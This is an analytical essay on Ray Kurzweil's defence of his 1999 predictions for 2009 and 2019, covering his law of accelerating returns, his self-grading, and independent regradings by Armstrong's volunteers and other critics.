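# Ray Kurzweil's defense of his forecasting record and of his predictions for 2019

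## What Kurzweil predicted in 1999 and the theory behind it

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and author who has written forecasts about computing since the 1980s. He built a machine that reads print aloud for blind people, developed music synthesizers and speech recognition, and later joined Google as a researcher. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in enough detail for readers to check the first two against what happened. Kurzweil counts 86 percent of his forecasts for 2009 as right or nearly right. Outside graders scored his forecasts far lower, especially those for 2019. He mainly replies that the underlying trends went as he described and that some of the products arrived a few years late.

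Kurzweil first used forecasting as a business tool. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) recalls concluding around 1980 that most inventions fail because of bad timing, even when the device works. The inventor launches before the supporting technology exists or after the opportunity has passed. Hoping to make educated guesses, he collected data on how fast various technologies were improving and found that the curves were much smoother than he had expected. He writes that he still uses the theory mainly to time his own projects.

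Kurzweil's record now also lends weight to predictions that nobody can check yet. He expects a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges conversing with it could not tell it from a human. For about 2045 he expects the "Singularity", his name for when people merge with machine intelligence and multiply their own. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he stresses that he has held to the 2029 date since 1999, and his publisher advertises on the jacket that dozens of his long-range predictions have come true. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes his "quiet confidence" in forecasts that strike others as outrageous. John Rennie pointed out in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* that Kurzweil's ventures also depend on the credibility of his vision, among them a training company that charged $15,000 for nine days of executive classes.

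### How the book makes its predictions

The forecasts fill the last of the three parts of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, with one chapter for each of the four years. The chapters for 2009 and 2019 have much the same headings, from "The Computer Itself" to education, disabilities, business and politics. Kurzweil writes in the present tense, as if reporting from the year itself: "Computers are now largely invisible." He gives no probabilities or margins of error. After describing the year, he talks with Molly, an invented reader who lives in it. In the 2009 chapter, he asks her how his predictions have done. She says not very well, because the translating telephones constantly make mistakes, but she uses one to talk to her fiancé's father in Belgium. The exchange raises the question of what counts as a correct prediction, which people actually disputed a decade later.

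Rad Geek (2009), in *Claim Chowder*, reposted Kurzweil's chapter on 2009 when that year arrived, with critical commentary. The chapter's sentences are difficult to grade. For example, one predicts that "People typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies", linked by a "body LAN", or local network. A grader has to decide whether people carry that many computers, and whether each processor inside a phone or a desktop printer counts as one (Kurzweil later counted roughly that way). The devices also have to communicate with each other, and the arrangement has to be typical, though Kurzweil does not specify whether he means office workers, Americans or everybody.

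He scored that sentence as a single prediction, but he scored the chapter's opening remark, that people mainly use portable computers and that these have become much lighter and thinner, as two. He counted 147 predictions in the chapter. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, divided the forecasts into 172 statements for a volunteer grading he organized in 2013, according to *Assessing Kurzweil*. Neither count is wrong, but any percentage depends on how the forecasts are divided, because an easy claim split in two counts twice.

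Words of quantity cause as much trouble as the cuts. The chapters are full of "most", "commonly", "routinely" and "typically", but many sentences have no such word. A commenter on the results post of *Assessing Kurzweil* observed that "X is Y" can mean that X is always, usually or occasionally Y, or Y at least once. A generous grader and a strict one can therefore agree on every fact about 2009 and still give different scores. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) used the book as one of five case studies in how to judge forecasts about artificial intelligence.

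### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases these chapters on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He first states it as a claim about evolution, that as order increases in an evolutionary process, the time between important events gets shorter. By "order" he means information that fits a purpose, as DNA fits an organism for survival. He treats technology as a continuation of evolution because people use each generation of tools to make the next. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but by the 1990s they were using existing computers to design new ones.

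In that form the law is hard to test, since somebody has to choose which events are important. The narrower version that supports dated forecasts, as Kurzweil stated it in 2010, is that basic measures of information technology follow predictable, exponential paths, whichever technology is used and whether or not there is a war or a recession. In 2001 he had written that the law applies to all technology, though most measurably to information technology. By 2010 he was excluding other technologies outright, and he answered a joke about the growing number of blades on razors by saying that shavers are not an information technology yet.

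The measure he relies on most is the price-performance of computation, the calculations per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. Plain exponential growth in this quantity means

P(t) = P0 × 2^(t/T)

where P0 is the starting value, t the time elapsed and T the doubling time. Suppose a given sum buys one million calculations per second today. If T is two years, ten years bring five doublings, and the same sum buys 32 million. If T is one year, there are ten doublings and it buys 1,024 million. Small differences in T therefore become enormous over the decades Kurzweil deals in.

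On a logarithmic chart, where each equal step up the vertical axis multiplies the value by ten, plain exponential growth is a straight line. A shorter doubling time makes the line steeper. In double exponential growth the doubling time itself keeps shrinking, so the line bends upward. Kurzweil derives this in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. He assumes that computing power is proportional to the stock of knowledge about building computers, and that this knowledge grows in proportion to computing power. Those two assumptions give a plain exponential. He then adds that spending on computing grows exponentially as well, and lets knowledge grow in proportion to power multiplied by spending. The result has an exponential inside the exponent:

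W(t) = A × exp(B × e^(ct))

with W for knowledge and A, B and c constants. For the twentieth century he fits a formula of the same kind to real machines, with S as the calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

On this curve, the doubling time is about 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2000. These figures are close to the three years, two years and one year that Kurzweil usually quotes for the early, middle and late twentieth century.

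By Kurzweil's own numbers, growth in computing stayed exponential, but the acceleration did not continue. In the 1999 book he plotted 49 machines, from mechanical calculators to a 1998 Pentium computer, and reported that the best-fitting curve was close to a straight line with a slight upward bend. He thought the bend might come from two separate trends interacting. Kurzweil (2001) was more certain in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, where he again plotted 49 machines and wrote that he "didn't get a straight line" but "another exponential curve". By 2010 he was calling the growth perfectly smooth and doubly exponential. In 2024, however, he described the trend as a "roughly straight line", with price-performance doubling about every sixteen months and a dollar buying some 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005. Those two figures are consistent with each other but not with his earlier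 formula, which gives a gain of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023.

His date for brain-sized computing depended on that acceleration. The 1999 book predicted that a $1,000 computer would perform a trillion calculations per second in 2009, and that a $4,000 device would perform 20 million billion, his estimate for the human brain, in 2019. That is a 5,000-fold gain per dollar in ten years, or one doubling about every ten months. (The book's contents page gives the 2019 price as $1,000, which would require a doubling about every eight months.) Part of the jump may reflect a change of unit, because the 2001 essay counts the simple operations of neural networks from 2000 onward and assumes they are at least a hundred times cheaper than ordinary calculations. The essay's model already puts the $1,000 brain equivalent at about 2023, although a few paragraphs later he writes that personal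 computers will reach that level around 2020.

### Why he expects the trend to outlast any one technology

Kurzweil agrees that no single method of computing can improve forever. Each one follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then rapidly, then leveling off as engineers exhaust the method. He expects the approaching limit to push money and research toward a replacement, which follows its own S-curve, and he argues that these successive curves together form a long exponential. Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, gives the example of vacuum tubes. In the 1950s engineers kept shrinking the tubes until they could not make them any smaller and still maintain the vacuum. Transistors, which already had a niche in portable radios, then replaced them.

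He counts five such methods: mechanical devices, electrical relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, applies only to the fifth. In 1999 he expected it to end by about 2020 and expected three-dimensional circuits to carry on "without missing a beat".

Kurzweil himself addresses two objections. The first is that exponential growth always meets a limit, as when rabbits reach a new continent and multiply until the food runs short. He answers that computing draws on better design tools and human ingenuity, which he considers practically unlimited. The second came from Randy Isaac of IBM, who regarded Moore's law as a set of expectations and goals that the chip industry holds itself to. Kurzweil replies that the trend goes back to the tabulating machines of the 1890 census,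 long before there was a chip industry. This is a good answer about the trend's origin, but it doesn't establish that the next replacement technology will be ready on time. His evidence for that is four past transitions, all identified in hindsight.

### Trend forecasts and adoption forecasts

Even if the law held exactly, it would support only some of the forecasts in the 1999 chapters. A trend forecast gives a value for a measure of computing, such as a trillion calculations per second for $1,000 in 2009. An adoption forecast is about which products people will use and how widely. In the chapter for 2009, for instance, people dictate most of their text to a computer and carry out at least half of all transactions online. People arguing about Kurzweil's record often confuse the two, using a smooth chart of computing power to defend a forecast about spectacles or robots, or an unpopular gadget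 to refute the chart.

Kurzweil made a similar distinction in 2010, when he wrote that price-performance and capacity are predictable but that nobody can predict which project, company or technical standard will win in the market. He had conceded in 1999 that hardware as powerful as the brain would not automatically match human intelligence, because the software matters equally. Adoption also depends on what people want. Cheaper computing makes dictation more accurate, but it doesn't affect whether people in a shared office want to speak their letters aloud. Kurzweil did not always limit himself to what he considered predictable. The law implies that some technology will succeed the flat chip, but in the chapter for 2019 he names a specific one, lattices of carbon nanotubes, and describes it as already prevalent.

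When a forecast of computing power based on a trend is too high, the error can be converted into a delay. If computers are ten times slower than forecast and price-performance doubles every year, the forecast is about 3.3 years late; with a doubling time of sixteen months, it is about 4.4 years late. The delay can't be calculated this way for a product that few people use in the predicted year. The product may be three years from success, or people may never want it, and the trend in computing power can't be used to tell which.

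The main exchanges over the record, in order:

- 2009: Rad Geek
- 2010: Kurzweil; John Rennie
- 2013: Stuart Armstrong
- 2014: Armstrong and colleagues
- 2020: Stuart Armstrong
- 2022: Holden Karnofsky; Dan Luu
- 2024: Kurzweil

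## Kurzweil's own count: 86 percent correct

Kurzweil first added up his results in January 2010, in a letter to the blogger Michael Anissimov, who had listed forecasts for 2009 that he considered failures. Kurzweil counted 108 predictions, and IEEE Spectrum later printed his tally as a table. In October he published a much longer self-assessment, which covers 147 predictions and grades and briefly discusses each one.

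| Kurzweil's grade | January 2010 | October 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct | 89 (82.4%) | 115 (78.2%) |
| Essentially correct | 13 (12.0%) | 12 (8.2%) |
| Partially correct | 3 (2.8%) | 17 (11.6%) |
| About ten years off | 2 (1.9%) | no separate grade |
| Wrong | 1 (0.9%) | 3 (2.0%) |
| Total | 108 | 147 |

Kurzweil counts a forecast as "entirely correct" if it was true by the end of 2009, and as "essentially correct" if it was not yet true by then but likely to come true within a year or two. His headline figure combines the two categories, and was 94.4 percent in January and 86.4 percent in October. The "entirely correct" forecasts alone make up 82.4 and 78.2 percent.

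When he presents the October totals, he doesn't mention the January count or explain why 108 predictions became 147. His score fell by eight points, which suggests that he didn't split up easy forecasts to raise it. Going through the chapter item by item seems to have made him stricter. Compared with January, he counted 26 more forecasts as entirely correct and 14 more as only partially correct.

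Kurzweil also gives himself no credit in the 86 percent for the 17 partially correct forecasts. One was that synthetic voices would sound fully human. He found the best ones remarkably natural for a few sentences, but in longer passages he could still tell they were synthetic. Half credit for all 17 would have raised his score to 92 percent. In the same document, he reviews forecasts from his other writings, including one that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, but he doesn't count those in the percentage either.

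### The rules he graded by

The book jumps from 2009 to 2019 to 2029, and Kurzweil argues that he was therefore forecasting by decade, not by year. On this view, a product that became common in 2011 confirms the chapter on 2009 well enough. He adds that his critics had never objected that he was a few years off. They had said that he was off by decades or centuries, or that the thing would never happen. (He uses the same argument for a machine that passes the Turing test in 2033 instead of 2029.)

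This is reasonable for somebody who set out to describe the general state of technology. But some of the twelve "essentially correct" predictions had still not come true when he graded them, so he had to forecast again to count them. One was that supercomputers would match the human brain in 2009, at 20 million billion calculations per second, or 20 petaflops. When he wrote the assessment, the fastest machine in the world ran at roughly an eighth of that speed. He relied on IBM's announcement that Sequoia, a 20-petaflop computer, would begin operating in 2012. Being three years late is good for a forecast from the 1990s, but it is more than "a year or two".

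His second rule is to read words as he meant them when he wrote the book. He used "personal computer" to mean any computer that serves an individual, so he counts phones and music players, even though the term has since become a marketing category for desktops and laptops.

He also wants critics to read his words about quantity literally, so "common" doesn't mean universal and "many" doesn't mean most. He points out that he wrote that cables were disappearing, not that they were gone. He treats a few real users as enough to support his prediction that people would use eyeglasses with built-in displays, and cites a US Army brigade and some Japanese consumer products.

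Finally, he accuses critics of selection bias. One commentator listed three accurate predictions and five false ones, leaving out almost all of the 127 that Kurzweil considers right or nearly right. He had made the same complaint earlier about a Newsweek article, in a reply excerpted in Foresight Institute's *Kurzweil responds to Newsweek*. He is right that nobody can calculate a success rate from a list of failures, but that doesn't settle whether he graded the other forecasts properly.

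### How he graded particular forecasts

Kurzweil's strongest example is his hardware forecast of a trillion calculations per second for $1,000. In his self-assessment, he cites an Nvidia graphics card with a peak speed of 0.9 trillion for about $500, and puts the rest of the computer at another $500. A graphics card reaches its peak speed only on work that it can divide into many parallel pieces. Even so, he predicted both the price and the speed almost exactly, ten years ahead.

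He is more generous with a related forecast, that idle computers on the internet would form virtual supercomputers with the capacity of the brain. His main example is Folding@home, a Stanford project that uses volunteers' computers to simulate proteins. He gives its speed as 3.874 petaflops, 19 percent of his estimate for the brain. He grades the forecast "correct", though by his stated rules it was at best "essentially correct".

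The forecasts about products depend much more on interpretation. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", including rings and earrings, and he marks this correct. He recalls that portable computers in the 1990s were heavy and carried under an arm, whereas by 2009 people kept them in shirt pockets, hung them from belt loops or clipped an iPod nano to a blouse. He also cites hearing aids, an Adidas running shoe with a microprocessor in the sole, and a market researcher's estimate that 500 million processors went into wearable products in 2009.

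The shoe matches the forecast exactly, but Kurzweil doesn't say how many people wore it. People commonly carried phones and music players, but a phone in a jacket pocket isn't embedded in the jacket. His rule about the language of the 1990s helps his case on "personal computer" but not on "embedded", which meant the same thing in 1999 as in 2009.

Kurzweil grades as "essentially correct" his forecast that people would typically have a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. His example is a person at a desk with a phone, a camera, an iPod or a wireless headset in their pockets, and a computer, a printer and some communication equipment on the desk. Each device contains one or more computers, so he reaches "close to a dozen". He then notes that manufacturers were starting to put two, four or eight processor cores on a chip. Counting each core as a computer, he expects the total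 to pass a dozen very soon. If cores count as computers, the forecast could come true through a change in chip design, without anybody carrying or using more devices.

He counts similarly for the average household, which he had predicted would own more than a hundred computers. His source gives an average of about 30 per home, not including cars. He adds three dozen for a car, concludes that many homes come close to 100, and grades this prediction "essentially correct" too. By his numbers, a home with one car has about 66 computers and would need a second car to pass 100.

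Kurzweil marks as correct his forecast that most portable computers would have no keyboard, because music players, cameras, phones, tablets and game players far outnumbered laptops. The original passage supports this broad reading of "portable computer", since it describes devices that make phone calls, give directions and monitor the body. But he uses the term more narrowly when he compares sales of laptops with sales of desktops to show that people mainly used portable computers. This inconsistency doesn't change his score, because both forecasts are correct if the term covers phones and music players.

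Kurzweil had predicted that people would commonly use translating telephones for many pairs of languages, and he concedes that in June 2009 nobody could buy one. By that December, several companies had released translation apps for smartphones. One of them, Jibbigo, translated speech between Spanish and English and later became the most popular iPhone app in Japan within days of its launch there. Kurzweil grades the forecast "essentially correct", noting that he had written "commonly used" and not "ubiquitous". But an app's ranking reflects recent downloads, which don't show that people regularly used it for conversation. He had also predicted in the same chapter that hearing people would commonly use listening machines to translate speech, and he grades that prediction fully correct based on the same app.

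He also marks as correct a forecast that many children would teach themselves to read on personal computers before starting grade school. He admits that this may not be true of most children but stands by "many". He cites studies in which computer use was associated with better development in three- and four-year-olds, a finding that 9 percent of four-year-olds could already read books on their own, and a study of early readers in which computers often came up as an influence. None of this shows how many children taught themselves to read on a computer. About four million American children are born each year, so 9 percent would be about 360,000 early readers. The forecast is too vague to be proved wrong, since a generous reader could say "many" even if only a tenth of them had learned that way.

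He also gives himself a point for some fairly undemanding forecasts, such as that the United States would remain the leading economy and that virtual reality would not yet offer a satisfactory sense of touch. Nine more concern reading and navigation aids for children, dyslexic students and blind people, and for each he cites products or studies from companies he founded. These are real successes. His company's phone software, released in 2008, read signs and printed pages aloud to blind people much as he had described. But the nine forecasts overlap heavily, so he counts a single achievement several times.

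Disputes over a handful of forecasts can't lower Kurzweil's score much. If a stricter grader rejected the clothing, the dozen computers, the translating telephones and the young readers, he would still score 84 percent. To push him below half, the grader would have to reject 54 of the 127 forecasts he counted as correct. A serious challenge therefore had to regrade a large share of the chapter rather than list a few embarrassing misses.

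### The three forecasts he marked wrong

One of the three is that people would create most text by speaking. Kurzweil reports that millions used dictation software but concedes that they didn't produce most text with it, and he thinks this might plausibly change within ten years. Elsewhere in the chapter, he made nearly the same prediction, that dictation software would produce the majority of text. He grades that version "partially correct", although he again concedes that most text wasn't dictated.

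Kurzweil marks his forecast about driving "wrong (about ten years off)". To support this estimate, he describes the robot car races that the Pentagon's research agency held between 2004 and 2007, and Google's test cars, which had driven 140,000 miles. But he had predicted intelligent roads, on which a car would lock onto sensors built into the highway and the driver could sit back. Google's cars needed no such highway. He was right that cars would drive themselves, but "ten years off" accounts only for the delay and not for his error about how they would do it.

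The last concerns a company "west of the Mississippi and north of the Mason-Dixon Line" that would be worth more than a trillion dollars. He meant Microsoft, partly as a joke, and Microsoft was worth a quarter of a trillion in 2010. He points out that PetroChina briefly passed a trillion in 2007 and that Beijing is technically west of the Mississippi and north of the line. He doesn't take credit for this, because he had been thinking of American companies. He grades this prediction by what he meant rather than by what its wording could cover, which is a stricter standard than the one he applied to processor cores.

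### How he has quoted the figure since

Kurzweil has repeated the 86 percent for fifteen years, but he has described it differently each time. In March 2012 Alex Knapp wrote in Forbes that the forecasts for 2009 were mostly inaccurate, and Forbes published Kurzweil's reply. 33rd Square's *Ray Kurzweil Defends His Predictions* (2012) includes a long excerpt. In the reply, Kurzweil defined "essentially correct" as having come true in 2010 or 2011. In October 2010 he had based that grade on what he expected to happen, but by March 2012 both years were over and he could have checked. He again counted twelve "essentially correct" predictions. At least one of them, about the supercomputer, did not meet the new definition, because he himself said that Sequoia would not start operating until 2012.

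In the same reply, Kurzweil wrote that even the three forecasts he had marked wrong "were not all wrong". He graded his forecast of driverless cars "wrong" because the technology was experimental, but Google's cars had by then driven more than 200,000 miles, and Nevada had issued rules for driverless vehicles. He said people praised him for foreseeing such cars when others thought they were centuries away.

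By 2017 Kurzweil was describing his results more precisely than he had graded them. *Why Futurist Ray Kurzweil Isn't Worried About Technology Stealing Your Job* (Lev-Ram, 2017) reports that he told Fortune that 86 percent of his predictions were correct and that 78 percent were "exactly to the year". The 78 percent are the forecasts that he judged true by the end of 2009, and many had come true well before that. For example, he had predicted that telephone calls would be mainly wireless, and his own evidence is that mobile users outnumbered landline users worldwide by 2002. "Exactly to the year" is also hard to reconcile with his argument that he had never been forecasting by year.

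He gave another version on March 12, 2025, in the podcast episode TWiT's *A Liter of Computronium* (2025). The host, Leo Laporte, said he had read that Kurzweil's success rate was 86 percent and asked whether his prediction of human-level artificial intelligence in 2029 was still on target. According to TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript* (2025), which covers a rebroadcast of the interview on December 31, Kurzweil answered that he had made 147 predictions about 2009 and that "86% were correct within one year". In Forbes he had given the same percentage but allowed two years. TWiT's *Beyond AGI*, a written summary of the conversation, gives the 86 percent as a reason for his confidence in the 2029 date.

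Kurzweil told Laporte which year the number covered, but his admirers tend to be less specific. In Penguin Random House's *Praise for The Singularity is Nearer*, Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, commends his "accurate projections of what is likely to happen and when". All 147 of the graded forecasts describe 2009. When Kurzweil cited the percentage in 2025 to support a date four years away, it included none of his forecasts for 2019, although that year had ended more than five years earlier.

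## How critics and supporters answered his count

Kurzweil's critics started by collecting failures. *Disappointment in the Future*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduced a list of his forecasts for 2000 to 2009 before the decade was over and commented that it was "not looking good". Michael Anissimov's list of January 2010 had seven items. In his reply, Kurzweil gave his own count and defended the disputed forecasts, including three-dimensional chips, eyeglass displays and translating telephones, so the two sides were soon arguing about what particular sentences meant.

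In Forbes, Alex Knapp graded only twelve of the 147 forecasts, too few to support his article's headline that they were mostly inaccurate. Kurzweil objected to the headline in the reply that 33rd Square excerpted, but his answers on the individual forecasts are weaker. He had predicted that people would dictate most text, a forecast Knapp called "not even close". Kurzweil answered that people very commonly dictate messages to their phones, and that a question spoken to Siri, Apple's voice assistant, is text too, but common use doesn't show that most text is dictated. For his forecast that human musicians would routinely jam with computer musicians, he cited Guitar Hero, a video game in which players press buttons in time with recorded songs.

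Kurzweil had a better argument about medicine. Knapp rejected a forecast that bioengineered treatments would reduce deaths from cancer and heart disease, and he took bioengineering to mean gene therapy. Kurzweil objected that the word also covers stem cell therapy, which he said could now repair damage from a heart attack. But he gave no figures for deaths, which the forecast was about.

The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, quotes Knapp's verdict on another forecast, that advances in computing would bring continued economic expansion. Knapp called it "Wrong in every way", pointing to the collapse of the technology bubble and a decade of stagnation. In his own report, Kurzweil had marked a similar forecast correct because it allowed for "occasional corrections". His table shows that American output grew by about 20 percent after inflation between 1999 and 2009, or between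 9 and 10 percent per person, and that output per person fell in both 2008 and 2009. Knapp overstated his case, but Kurzweil had also forecast prosperity, and these figures are poor evidence of it.

The New Atlantis also warned readers that Kurzweil's reply cited a detailed report on his accuracy without mentioning that he had written it. This isn't quite fair, because later in the same reply he calls it "my report".

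### Unoriginal hits and flexible wording

John Rennie, a former editor in chief of Scientific American, argued more broadly in IEEE Spectrum in late 2010 that Kurzweil's clearest successes often lacked originality. Admirers cite Kurzweil's prediction in *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) that portable computers would connect to libraries and information services around the world. Rennie replied that the French already had much of this. Their government began giving telephone subscribers free terminals for the Minitel network in 1981, and people used them to look up phone numbers, buy train tickets and exchange messages. By 1987 the French were using almost three million terminals, and about 750,000 Americans subscribed to online services.

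Rennie's evidence also helps Kurzweil a little. The figure of three million comes from a New York Times article that called the vision of an electronic society "illusory" in the United States. Kurzweil took a risk by forecasting three years later that such services would spread anyway, even if other people had had the idea first. Rennie conceded that the precedents discredit only the praise for the forecast's originality, not the forecast itself. In any case, the forecast isn't part of the 86 percent.

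*Kurzweil Part 2* (2011), a post on a personal blog, extends the complaint to the chapter on 2009. Its examples are the disappearing cables and the $1,000 computer performing a trillion calculations per second, which the blogger says "everyone was predicting". Kurzweil's computer forecast gave a price and a speed, so it was more specific than the general expectation that computers would get faster and cheaper. That expectation would still have been correct if the speed had been ten times lower.

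Rennie also complained about loopholes in the predictions. Kurzweil said in a 2005 talk that by 2010 computers would disappear into our clothing and surroundings and write images directly onto our retinas. Taken literally, this was false. If he only meant that phones and other small devices would do the work of computers, it was already true when he spoke, since the Treo and BlackBerry smartphones had come out in 2002. On that reading, he was predicting only that such devices would get better and more popular.

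Rennie found another loophole in a conversation between Kurzweil and his invented reader. The main text of the 1999 book suggests only that a new class of drugs, which stop tumors from growing blood vessels, would help reduce cancer. The invented reader then reports from the future that bioengineered treatments, especially these drugs, have eliminated most forms of cancer as a major killer, and Kurzweil replies that he wasn't willing to predict that. Rennie called this having it both ways. A grader can fairly count only the main text, but the book's actual readers may well remember the more exciting version.

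Rennie's main objection was that Kurzweil read his predictions loosely or literally depending on which helped him. When critics took his prediction about computers in clothing literally, Kurzweil called their interpretations "myopic". But he defended his prediction about eyeglass displays on its exact wording, since he had never written that they would be common.

The dispute over three-dimensional chips was easier to check. Kurzweil had predicted that they would be in common use by 2009, and in January 2010 he told Anissimov that "many if not most" semiconductors were already three-dimensional. Rennie cited a 2008 survey by Yole Développement, a French market research firm, which projected that three-dimensional devices would make up about 25 percent of the memory market by 2015 and only about 6 percent of the rest of the chip market. Kurzweil's full report is dated October 2010 but cites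 events from that December, after Rennie's article. In it he still insists that his prediction is "not false", but he makes the narrower claim that most chips for camera sensors and tiny mechanical devices are three-dimensional. He also includes an analysts' forecast that one leading type of three-dimensional chip would reach 6 percent of the whole market by 2015.

Kurzweil also published an objection to Rennie's article. According to an editor's comment that IEEE Spectrum added on December 30, 2010, he began with the word "foolproof" and emphasized it. Rennie had not used that word. An editor had inserted it by mistake after Rennie reviewed the text, and the magazine expressed regret. Kurzweil's complaint about the word was legitimate, but it doesn't affect the market figures.

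Rennie allowed Kurzweil some leeway on dates and thought he was very good on trends. But Kurzweil says he studies trends to time products, and Rennie observed that anyone who had built a business around computerized chauffeurs or real-time speech translation could have been in trouble.

### Grading the whole chapter

Aaron Saenz, a writer for the website Singularity Hub, defended Kurzweil in 2010. A year later he argued that this kind of grading was too subjective and lacked a baseline to compare scores with. The Long Now Foundation, in *is kurzweils future arriving*, praised Rennie's article and remarked on how "sticky" it can be to judge such predictions. The foundation hosts a $20,000 bet between Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on whether a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029. The two men negotiated elaborate rules for the bet in advance, but every grader of Kurzweil's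 book has had to invent rules because the book has none.

Stuart Armstrong began in 2012 by choosing ten predictions at random and grading them himself. As he recalls in *Assessing Kurzweil*, he found five true to some extent, four false to some extent and one impossible to classify. The sample was small, but choosing it at random avoided the selection bias that Kurzweil complained about. If 86 percent of the chapter's predictions had met Armstrong's standards, a random draw of ten would contain six or fewer successes only about 4 percent of the time. The gap is therefore unlikely to be bad luck, and the two men may have applied different standards.

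To rely less on his own judgment, Armstrong recruited nine volunteers for the 2013 grading. Armstrong and colleagues report that each volunteer received the numbers 1 to 172 in random order and worked down the list, grading the corresponding statements as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. Everyone graded at least ten, and one volunteer, Olivia Schaefer, graded all 172. The instructions allowed a forecast to come true as late as 2011, about as generous as Kurzweil's own rule. They also emphasized that a forecast had to be useful to someone planning in 1999, not just impressive in hindsight.

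The nine volunteers made 531 assessments:

| Assessment | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 | 27% |
| Weakly true | 82 | 15% |
| Cannot decide | 58 | 11% |
| Weakly false | 73 | 14% |
| False | 172 | 32% |

Armstrong reports that volunteers judged statements true or weakly true in 42 percent of their assessments and false or weakly false in 46 percent. (The first figure adds two rounded shares, and the raw counts give 43 percent.) Each statement received about three assessments. Schaefer alone made almost a third of all the assessments, but when Armstrong gave each volunteer equal weight, the results changed by only about one percentage point.

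A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, was harsher, placing 30 percent of the predictions on the true side and 57 percent on the false side. Armstrong and his colleagues give this result less weight because the exercise was neither blinded nor randomized. Both groups' results were far below Kurzweil's own count of 86 percent.

Dan Luu, a programmer who compared the records of several well-known futurists in 2022, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7 percent. He graded a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions rather than the chapter on 2009, because Peter Diamandis had cited the list as evidence of the 86 percent figure.

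### Why the scores are so far apart

The scores differ partly because people grade different forecasts. Luu's list and Kurzweil's chapter are different sets, so the 7 percent doesn't directly contradict the 86 percent. According to *Kurzweil Part 2*, Kurzweil's book set apart a list of twelve predictions for 2009, and most of those were wrong. The blogger accuses him of inflating the count until nobody could check them all. Kurzweil could answer that the other forecasts are in the book too, and that a fair grader has to include them.

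The score also depends on how a grader divides the text. Kurzweil predicted intelligent highways and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. He counted the whole passage as a single prediction about driving and marked it wrong, for a score of zero out of one. The 2013 grading treated the remark about local roads as a separate statement. One volunteer marked the intelligent roads false and the conventional ones true, so Kurzweil scored one out of two by predicting that local roads would change little.

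The finer division helped Kurzweil here. Elsewhere, he divided his own text just as finely. He counted a single sentence about video games as two successes, one for predicting realistic sights and sounds and another for predicting the lack of a realistic sense of touch. A few items later, he counted another success for writing that this lack had kept virtual sex out of the mainstream. He also counted a passage on buying, renting and sharing digital media as three successes.

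Related predictions tend to succeed or fail together. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* gave the example of four predictions, the last three of which depend on the first. If the first comes true, the forecaster can claim four successes, but if it fails, he may count all four as one mistake. Another commenter pointed out that someone could make a thousand predictions about computer speed in consecutive minutes, and nearly all would be right or wrong together.

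Even so, the divisions can't explain most of the gap. If Kurzweil had counted the sentence on games and the passage on media as one success each, he would still have 124 out of 144, or 86 percent. If Armstrong had cut Kurzweil's 147 predictions into 172 and all 25 additional statements had been false, Kurzweil's 127 successes would still come to 74 percent.

How partly true predictions are counted makes a larger difference to the score. Of the 531 assessments, 27 percent were "true", and 43 percent were either "true" or "weakly true". Leaving out the undecided ones raises the latter figure to 48 percent. Readers who regraded Armstrong's ten random items disagreed even more. One gave Kurzweil four out of ten, while another, who required every part of a prediction to be basically right, gave him one or two.

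The rest depends on what words like "common" mean and on what people were using in 2009. One commenter suspected that Kurzweil says "common" when a product is merely on sale. Another thought that the volunteers might not know how widely some technologies had spread, and that Kurzweil might overestimate it. This commenter proposed showing the volunteers Kurzweil's evidence and counting how many changed their minds, which would be a good way to separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about language.

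### What would count as a good score

Armstrong thinks well of Kurzweil as a forecaster. He argued that even 30 percent is much better than chance, because these were not yes-or-no questions and a detailed forecast can fail in many ways. He and his colleagues called 42 percent "impressive" because many of the forecasts were specific and some failed for that reason. They concluded that people should trust Kurzweil's model of exponential trends more than his judgment of his own results.

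When readers asked Armstrong what the chance rate was, he said he was relying on a subjective impression. Chance is a low standard because, as one reader noted, anybody who knows that the Earth will stay in its orbit can do better than random statements about the future. A comparison with what other people expected in 1999 would be more informative. One commenter, who had read the book in high school when it came out and marked in the margins which predictions seemed right, offered to look for the copy.

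A high percentage isn't necessarily impressive either. Luu gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100 percent, mostly for very conservative predictions.

Holden Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* offers a rough comparison with three science fiction writers who are famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. Karnofsky had the firm Arb Research collect and grade predictions from their nonfiction. The table covers predictions made at least 30 years ahead and leaves out ambiguous cases. The last row shows the volunteers' assessments of Kurzweil, treated the same way.

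| Forecaster | Years ahead | Correct | Incorrect | Correct share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | 30 or more | 23 | 29 | 44% |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 30 or more | 129 | 148 | 47% |
| Robert Heinlein | 30 or more | 19 | 41 | 32% |
| Kurzweil (2013 grading) | 10 | 228 | 245 | 48% |

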